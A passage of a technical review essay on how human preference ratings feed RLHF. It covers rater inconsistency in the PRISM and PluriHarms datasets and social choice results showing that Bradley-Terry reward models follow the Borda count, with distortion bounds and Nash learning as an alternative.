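In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave answers that were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion on the question. Researchers call an answer given without a real opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change sharply when "don't know" is an option.

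In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people may care about a question and still work out their answer on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. These constructed preferences depend on how the question is asked. People choose differently when they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they read that it has a 10% mortality rate. They also sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher when asked to score each one, so developers who convert ratings into comparisons can end up with the opposite of what people would choose.

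Groups can also read the same question differently, which psychologists call measurement non-invariance. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They will disagree about many responses even if they want the same things from a chatbot. Asking them again won't reveal the problem, because each applies their own reading consistently. (A rater who misreports on purpose could pass the same check.)

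In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They think training on some unstable ratings can be reasonable, because a rater who picks the same response in 75% of contexts still has a weak preference.

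Pure non-attitudes weaken the training signal in a predictable way. Suppose that 60% of raters have a firm preference between two responses, with 70% of them favoring the first, and that the other 40% of raters pick at random. If everyone judged the pair again, 80% would repeat their choice. The first response wins

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

of the comparisons, instead of the 0.70 it would win among raters with a view. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but the first response still scores higher. With enough data, random answers alone can't reverse the order. It takes answers that lean one way, for instance because of the wording.

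### The same response, scored twice

To see how often raters contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of identical or nearly identical responses scored by the same person. They found 683 pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The two responses were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the other 71, the texts differed, so the rater may have liked one better.

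They also write that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure, and it seems to come from a separate count in an appendix, where 55% of 43,933 similar pairs conflict. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four answers each, so it could contain up to 48,066 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If those are the pairs counted in the appendix, the 55% mostly reflects people preferring one model's answer to another's, as the study had asked them to.

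The better evidence is a set of 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same but the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the pairs by the likely cause of the difference.

| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
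| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure covers only pairs with scores at least 15 points apart, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that their sample can't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The pairs also overlap, since three ratings of one greeting make three pairs.

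The researchers relied heavily on content to sort the pairs. If they couldn't imagine a reason to prefer one score for a greeting over another, they classified the inconsistency as a non-attitude. This procedure largely explains the close match between content and category, which they cite as support for their scheme. All 25 non-attitudes involved pleasantries or factual questions. Only four of the 44 pairs concerned contested values, and none of those counted as a non-attitude. The sample therefore provides little evidence about whether people lack opinions on the moral and political questions that worry the researchers most.

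Differences in a rater's scores for the same response may also come from PRISM's interface. In the first turn of a conversation, each response appeared beside up to three others from randomly chosen models. If a rater opened two conversations with "Hello" and received the same greeting in both, the alternatives beside it would almost certainly have differed. The rater might reasonably score that greeting higher beside three clumsy replies than beside three better ones. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, response and model, but not the alternatives shown with the response.

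Raters may have given some of the repeated ratings at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers sampled from the same model, and these could be identical. In one of the 44 pairs, the rater had thanked the model for its advice, and the reply mentioned the investment tips it had given. A model is unlikely to repeat that reply word for word in another conversation, so the rater probably saw two copies side by side. If so, the difference in scores doesn't show an opinion changing over time.

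The slider may have added more noise. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers from participants and found a spike in scores at exactly 50, the slider's starting position. Of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri's team describes, four have a score of 50, including the "Hello" case. A rater who skipped one slider would appear to have very unstable views.

### Similar requests, different harm scores

For the other dataset in the analysis, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be to each of the same 150 requests to an AI system. The scale ran from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children). To find borderline cases, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. They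 then selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range, with no more than two versions of any one request.

No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency using seven pairs of similarly worded requests. These gave 673 pairs of scores, and in 240 of them (36%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. But the requests had been written to be similar in topic and different in harm, and Ghafouri's team judged only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected a careful rater to score one request higher, such as the more graphic of two requests for a story about children tormenting a cat. Raters did so by more than 15 points in about 106 cases, so the 240 apparent inconsistencies include these sensible judgments.

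A stricter count in the same paper leaves 78 cases, or 12%. In 47 of them, a rater gave equivalent requests scores more than 30 points apart. In the other 31, a rater scored the milder request more than 15 points higher than the worse one. In one case, a rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Even the stricter count depends on a single researcher's judgment of which pairs were equivalent.

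Most of the ratings seem to reflect something stable about the rater. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict their scores for the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it received everyone's average scores. If the ratings were mostly random, a person's own history would not have helped. Part of the improvement may come from learning that some people give high scores to everything, which is a habit in using the scale and not necessarily a value.

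### Whether inconsistent raters change the result

If inconsistency were only random, a large enough pool would average most of it away. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it leans toward leniency. They had language models sort the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater $a$ and theme $t$:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}.$$

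The ratio is the variance of the rater's scores within the theme divided by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied. Most raters averaged below 1. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

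The ratio is a seriously flawed measure of unstable opinions because it compares scores for different requests. A theme can contain both a mild question about privacy and a plan to stalk someone. A rater who tells them apart will have a higher ratio than one who condemns both equally.

The scale's upper limit could also contribute to the link with severity, because raters who find nearly everything very harmful have little room to vary. Dividing by each rater's own random variance removes only part of this effect. For example, one rater might score five mild requests 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five serious ones 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A stricter rater agrees about the order but adds 30 points to every score, up to the limit of 100, so the serious requests get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. On the serious theme, the first rater's ratio is about 0.20 and the stricter rater's is about 0.03, although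 both are equally sure of their views. On the mild theme, the stricter rater has the higher ratio, so the overall effect depends on the mix of themes. The correlation can't separate this effect from real instability.

The paper's appendix suggests that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for about 11% of prompts, not the 18.6% in its most quoted result. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, draws from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure probably adds the two, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The test also removed half of the raters, not just a few erratic ones, and some labels would change even if a developer kept a random half.

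Eleven percent would still matter, but it isn't clear that the filtered labels are better. A developer who applied this filter would mostly remove lenient raters. If their leniency is a sincere view about harm, the developer would be taking one side of a dispute over values while appearing to clean the data. Checking the remaining raters' demographics would probably not reveal this, because age, politics, education and other traits predicted inconsistency poorly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

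### Noise models, scale and attention checks

Some researchers would argue that better statistics can handle these problems, for example by including a reliability parameter for each rater in a Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise term would blur together failures that need different remedies, and that errors leaning toward leniency don't fit the usual assumption of symmetric noise. A model can also include a term for each rater's severity, which weakens the second objection. A more basic difficulty is that most datasets have only one rating of each item by each person, which is too little for any model to determine whether that person would give the same rating again.

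Adding raters reduces some errors but not others, as shown by two pairs of requests that the PluriHarms researchers treated as equivalent. In the first pair, 22% of raters scored two questions about finding security flaws in an app more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions, and the averages were 48 and 49. In the second pair, about a reactor, 24% of raters had gaps that large, but the averages were 80 and 65. More raters would make each average more precise but would not remove the 15-point difference. Either the wording swayed people or they saw a real difference between the requests that the researchers had missed.

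Inconsistent ratings may also come from careless raters, whom studies usually try to screen out with attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who passed such checks and were reliable on clear-cut items. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain all the inconsistencies, but passing a check doesn't show that a rater stayed attentive throughout. In PluriHarms, raters answered two catch questions in a questionnaire before the 150 requests, and the whole task typically took over an hour.

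### When several answers are acceptable

A rater with clear, stable views can still produce a misleading comparison if they would accept both responses. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Two raters might both accept either date, but if they must choose, one may pick 1957 and the other 1963, and the dataset then records a disagreement that the raters don't have.

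When raters split evenly between two responses, they may all find both acceptable, or half may find the first unacceptable and the other half the second. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses equal scores in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the comparisons whether either response would satisfy everyone or each would offend half the users.

Chua and colleagues let raters accept more than one answer. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters. Keeping only the most accepted answer on those prompts would discard others that most raters accepted. On 41% of all the prompts, answers tied for first place.

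Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers, so the observed 79% isn't evidence of a shared judgment about which answers are good. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were exercising judgment. For example, some accepted both a practical answer about solidarity with Gaza at work and one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

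Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices can create the single winner that developers then treat as the public's preference. Their study didn't include forced choices, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. But its participants often accepted more than one answer, which a comparison without a tie option can't record.

### Drop the answer, fix the question or keep the difference

The remedy for a doubtful rating depends on what went wrong. The table combines the tests and remedies that Ghafouri's team proposes with the format change that Chua's team used.

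| Diagnosis | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Show the same item to the same rater again, after a delay | Drop the rating or give it less weight, and offer an "unsure" option |
| Constructed preference | Ask for the same judgment in different words | Fix the question, for example by asking about accuracy and tone separately |
| Different readings of the question | Compare groups' answers item by item, and interview raters | Fix the question by defining terms and giving examples |
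| Several acceptable answers | Let raters accept more than one | Keep all the acceptable answers |
| A settled difference in values | Check that each rater's answers stay stable and that they read the question alike | Keep the difference |

The simplest of these tests is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job with 10,000 ratings would add only $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings. PRISM also suggests showing the same alternatives both times.

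A repeat test can't distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference, because both produce unstable answers, so it makes sense to try a clearer question before discarding anyone's ratings. If the answers then become stable, the rater already had a view. Some disagreements will remain after every test. When one rater scores a request 20 both times and another scores it 80 both times, and they understand the question the same way, there is no error left to remove, and an average of 50 would record a judgment that neither of them made.

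## What a single reward model does with disagreement

Sincere disagreements remain after a developer has dealt with careless answers and confusing questions. Fitting a reward model turns them into one ranking, as a voting rule does. Researchers have therefore analyzed RLHF using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the results in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that anyone who fits a reward model is using a particular voting rule, even if they mean to stay neutral about whose preferences prevail.

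### The Borda theorem

The rule is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival placed below it. For responses to a prompt, the Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

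Here $z$ is the alternative, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the theorem to RLHF. If a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can give every response any score, it ranks the responses in the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

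The proof is short. Training has reached its optimum when no small change to any score would reduce the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for $y$, so at the optimum every response's predicted average equals its actual average. The predicted average is the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

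Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda score (its average win rate) is 0.6. Response B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it scores 0.7. Response C scores 0.2. B ranks first, although most raters prefer A to B.

Solving the equations for this case gives scores of 0 for B, −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C. The table compares the resulting predictions with the raters' choices.

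| Comparison | Raters who choose the first response | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for A correctly average 60%, but the prediction for every pair is wrong, and the one for A and B is on the wrong side of 50%. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

The optimization step then magnifies the gap. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and the drift penalty $\tau$ is 1, the optimal policy produces B about 1.4 times as often as A. With $\tau = 0.1$, it produces B 21 times as often, and A, the favorite of 60% of the raters, nearly disappears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows that DPO, which trains without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

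Real datasets rarely contain many judgments of the same pair, so a reward model has to estimate these win rates from choices between similar responses. The theorem describes what the fitting procedure would produce under ideal conditions.

### Broad acceptance and overruled majorities

B may still be the right winner, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. A company that serves the same policy to everyone has a reason to prefer a response that all its users can accept. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring this kind of compromise over responses that a narrower majority backs and others dislike.

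The objection is that 60% of raters preferred A to either rival. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero et al., 2025) uses the same pattern of preferences, with five people choosing among three colors, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. The Borda count doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner, which is a response that wins a majority against every rival. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

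Critics of the Borda count add that it rewards blandness. Suppose half the raters rank a blunt answer first and a gentle one last, while the other half do the reverse. Everybody ranks a hedged answer second and a vague one third. The blunt and gentle answers each score 0.5, and the hedged answer scores 0.67. The hedged answer ties with both of them in direct comparisons, and comes first only because everyone prefers it to the vague answer. Users then get a response that no rater ranked first. That may be a fair settlement or a failure, depending on the subject. A company might want the hedged answer on abortion, but someone asking for criticism of a short story probably doesn't.

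A developer can switch to a different rule without noticing. Halpern and colleagues report that in many prominent deployments, developers reduce several raters' judgments of a pair to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the A, B, C example, this step looks like routine data cleaning but changes the winner to A, because A wins both of its contests.

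*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majorities when a single rater labels each comparison, but the "majority" for each pair is then just that rater's choice. If a rater were chosen at random for each of the three pairs in the example, B would win both of its comparisons 40% of the time and A would win both of its comparisons 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, leaving no winner.

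### Extra alternatives and near-duplicates

B's victory over A depends on C. If raters had seen only A and B, the reward model would have scored A higher. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement in social choice theory that a third option should not affect the order of two others. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that this requirement conflicts with others that seem just as reasonable. With three or more options, any rule that always yields a complete and consistent ranking, follows unanimous preferences and satisfies independence must copy one person's ranking. The Borda count avoids this because it lacks independence.

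For language models, the most troublesome extra alternatives are near-duplicates. A model often produces many versions of the same answer that differ in wording, order or length. Take the A, B, C example again and add three paraphrases of A, with raters indifferent among the four versions. Each version of A now scores

$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.6}{5} = 0.54,$$

while B scores $(4 \times 0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.52$. A wins, although nobody's opinion has changed. The number of paraphrases a model happens to generate can decide which substantive answer it learns to give. The study behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset found that language models' answers tend to be very similar, so this is a realistic worry.

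Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that a response counts for less when others are close to it. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other candidate. Adding another paraphrase then has little effect on the scores. Someone still has to define closeness, though, and two answers with nearly the same wording can differ by a word that changes the meaning.

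### Mild and strong preferences

A preference comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. For low-income students, that information may determine whether they can afford college. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain 20 points, including it adds 3.2 points per user on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor the response without it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

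The problem remains when raters' choices are noisy. Here are three populations choosing between the same two responses. Each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model based on their own preferences.

| Population | Share choosing the first response | Average advantage of the first response |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers the first (by 0.5) | 62% | +0.5 |
| 62% strongly prefer the first and 38% strongly prefer the second (by 5 either way) | 62% | +1.2 |
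| 85% mildly prefer the first (by 1) and 15% very strongly prefer the second (by 10) | 62% | −0.6 |

A reward model would give the first response a lead of 0.5 in all three cases. That is correct for the first population, too low for the second, and has the wrong sign for the third. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the related question of whether disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people or indifference that a forced choice conceals.

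Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count ignores how strongly raters prefer one response to another. A response's Borda score is its average percentile in the raters' rankings. If a rater ranks a response last, that ranking counts the same whether the response is slightly worse than the rest or catastrophic. This could be an advantage, since a rule that followed intensity would give the most power to whoever felt, or claimed to feel, most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

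The Borda order matches the order of average benefit if individual reactions vary around each response's average in the same way for every response, and the shape of that variation meets a mild condition. Random differences in taste might come close to this. Reactions to the Pell Grant do not, because they vary far more than reactions to an ordinary paragraph about essay deadlines.

### Distortion

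*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss from the missing information as distortion. Distortion is the average utility (benefit to users) of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy a training method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the benefit they could have had.

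Each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. A user chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. For large $\beta$ this is about $\beta/2$. Without the drift penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this expression, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, twice the minimum.

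| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their mistakes carry information about how strong their preferences are. People make more mistakes when they care less. Suppose that the 60% who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.94 against 0.60, but perfectly reliable raters choose A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, the raters who barely prefer A often choose B by mistake, so A wins only 38% of the comparisons.

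The proof of the lower bound uses a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, every response, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest, but nothing in the data identifies it. Any method's choice is therefore effectively random, and with many responses it will usually miss the special one and lose a factor of 2.5 in average utility.

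With the drift penalty, RLHF can do much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where raters mostly see comparisons involving a popular response that the starting model almost never produces. The penalty keeps the policy from moving to that response, leaving two others. Their scores depend mainly on how each did against the popular response rather than against each other, so the policy can end up producing the one with far lower utility. In such cases distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$, and it can be unlimited if the pairs that raters see follow an unfavorable pattern.

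These cases depend on a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model produces. Developers usually collect judgments on the current model's outputs, which should reduce the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of responses match exactly. Halpern and colleagues list a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The same analysis applies to LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks chatbots with a Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues point out that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and that their results imply that the ranking is sensitive to such choices.

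### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves the lowest possible distortion. Instead of scoring responses on a single scale, developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They use its predictions to decide contests between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and the one that more people would prefer wins. Training looks for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of the contest. With a fixed list of responses and no drift penalty, this equilibrium matches the result of maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s.

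If one response beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that response. In the A, B, C example it always gives A, so 40% of users get their least favorite response every time. The policy varies its answers when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No ranking is consistent with all three majorities, and the maximal lottery gives each response a third of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* cites a theorem that under very general preferences, the probability of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 as the rater pool grows. Real preferences are far from arbitrary, so the theorem doesn't show how often cycles occur in real feedback.

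The proof that Nash learning achieves the best bound starts from the shape of the logistic curve. Let $U(x)$ be the average utility of $x$. Gölz and colleagues show that

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\,\big(L\,U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\big),$$

where $L = 1/4$ is the slope of the curve at zero and $\ell = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac{1}{2})/\beta$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Now let $x$ come from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side averages at least zero. Therefore $U(y)/U(x)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which is the formula for the minimum distortion given earlier. The corresponding proof for the Borda count needs the inequality twice, because it compares responses only through their records against other alternatives, and this squares the bound.

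Nash learning keeps its guarantee when training penalizes drift from the starting model, as long as its policy is compared with the best policy that stays equally close to that model. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect it either, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change a maximal lottery, no matter how close they are to the original.

### Asking each rater twice

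Developers can recover some of the missing information by collecting at least two comparisons from each rater and recording that they came from the same person. For example, one population might not care whether answers are formal or casual, while in another, half the people strongly prefer formal answers and half strongly prefer casual ones. If each person makes one comparison, both populations split 50 to 50. If each person makes two, on different prompts, the indifferent raters choose the same style twice about half the time, while those with strong preferences do so nearly every time.

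*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a general version of this result. It represents each rater's preferences as a direction in a space of response features. One comparison per rater identifies the average direction, but not how widely raters differ. Two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of preferences, given enough raters.

A developer who cares about more than average benefit needs to know how users' preferences vary. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first.

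The second answer helps only if the training method uses the fact that both answers came from the same rater. Standard RLHF and Nash learning don't, and Gölz and colleagues show that the minimum distortion applies to both no matter how many comparisons each person makes. Many raters have judged hundreds of pairs, so this information often exists when the data are collected. Researchers can't do this kind of analysis on datasets released without rater records, such as HH-RLHF.

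### Ignoring a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes a reward model that can give each response any score. Under that assumption, if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. A real reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so its scores depend on one another through shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee can fail for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. The result covers a broad class of training losses, so replacing Bradley-Terry with another common loss would not avoid the problem.

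*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one rater. The numbers below are one instance of it. The rater cares about detail and politeness, and gives politeness twice as much weight. The reward model also gives each feature a weight, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1.

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
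|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers Z to Y, but the reward model puts Y above Z. Two of the three comparisons involve X, which is much more detailed than Y or Z, so training puts nearly all the weight on detail. Misjudging the small difference between Y and Z adds little to the training loss. The limit on the weights is imposed by hand in this example, but disagreement among several raters has a similar effect, because a large reward gap between two disputed responses makes some raters' recorded choices very improbable under the model.

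A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer and suitable limits on its size and parameters. They recover unanimity for linear models by requiring the comparisons to cover all directions in feature space evenly, with differences of equal length. Even then, the model's ranking can contradict majority preferences.

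Unanimity is rare in a large rater pool, so the failure may matter little there. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant where a few written principles replace the raters, as in Constitutional AI. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a developer would expect it to score higher.

### Evidence from data

All these theorems concern what can happen in some possible population. Far fewer studies address how often it happens to a trained model.

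Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the Borda theorem in a simulation. Some options had the same value for everyone, while others were worth a great deal to half the population and nothing to the rest. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility. For example, an option worth 0.7 to everyone has a Borda score of about 0.8. An option worth 1.8 to half the people and 0 to the other half has a higher average utility, 0.9, but a Borda score of 0.5.

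They then trained reward models on HH-RLHF, where some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained only on helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, the one trained only on harmlessness for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. A version that learned a range of scores for each response, and judged it by the low end of the range, reduced the 25% to 13%. The experiment shows that pooling conflicting judgments can have harmful practical effects. It doesn't test the Borda count against other rules, and the conflict came from the raters' instructions rather than their values.

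The available measurements of distortion are much lower than the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees. The study simulated one comparison per person for training, then used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning its best single policy would have given it 28% more utility. A method that could serve different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. Few people would find someone else's favorite coffee harmful or offensive, so contested topics could produce larger losses.

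*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) looked for majority and unanimous preferences that a linear reward model overrules, using a real dataset that records each rater's choices. Its training method lets each response's score depart slightly from the linear formula to respect these preferences, but penalizes both the departures and the formula's own errors. The resulting linear model had 16% fewer violations than one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Violations therefore occur in real data as well as in constructed examples, and most remained with the new method. But developers usually train the whole network instead of a linear formula on fixed features, and these figures don't show how often such a network violates these preferences.

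### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. Researchers have studied the strengths and weaknesses of many voting rules, so a developer can choose among them instead of ending up with the Borda count because of a statistical formula. The choice can't be purely technical, because Arrow's theorem means a developer has to give up at least one desirable property, and people with different values may reasonably disagree about which.

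Theorems about elections don't automatically apply to RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) examines how the differences between the two settings affect what those theorems imply for RLHF. For example, an election ballot lists every candidate, while a reward model has to judge prompts and responses that no rater saw. Halpern and colleagues add that a fair ranking of responses doesn't guarantee a fair policy, since optimization can make the policy give a narrowly favored response almost every time. A developer who adopts a better voting rule would still need to check the finished model.

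Making the choice openly would also give outsiders something specific to dispute. In the A, B, C example, a company could defend B because nobody ranks it last, or A because most people prefer it to either alternative. A company that says only that it trained on human preferences has given no reason for either choice.

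## How the choice of raters changes a trained model

The theorems about reward models describe idealized data. To find out how much raters matter in practice, researchers have studied trained models in two ways. Some ask models opinion-poll questions and compare their answers with people's. Others change the raters, or how the ratings are processed, and keep the rest of training the same. Only the second approach can show that the raters caused a difference, but the best-known results come from the first.

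### Giving opinion polls to language models

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded each model's probability for each answer letter, and compared these probabilities with the shares of poll respondents who had chosen each answer.

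Their measure of similarity uses the Wasserstein distance $W$, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps along the scale, that someone would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other. For a question with $N$ ordered answers,

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

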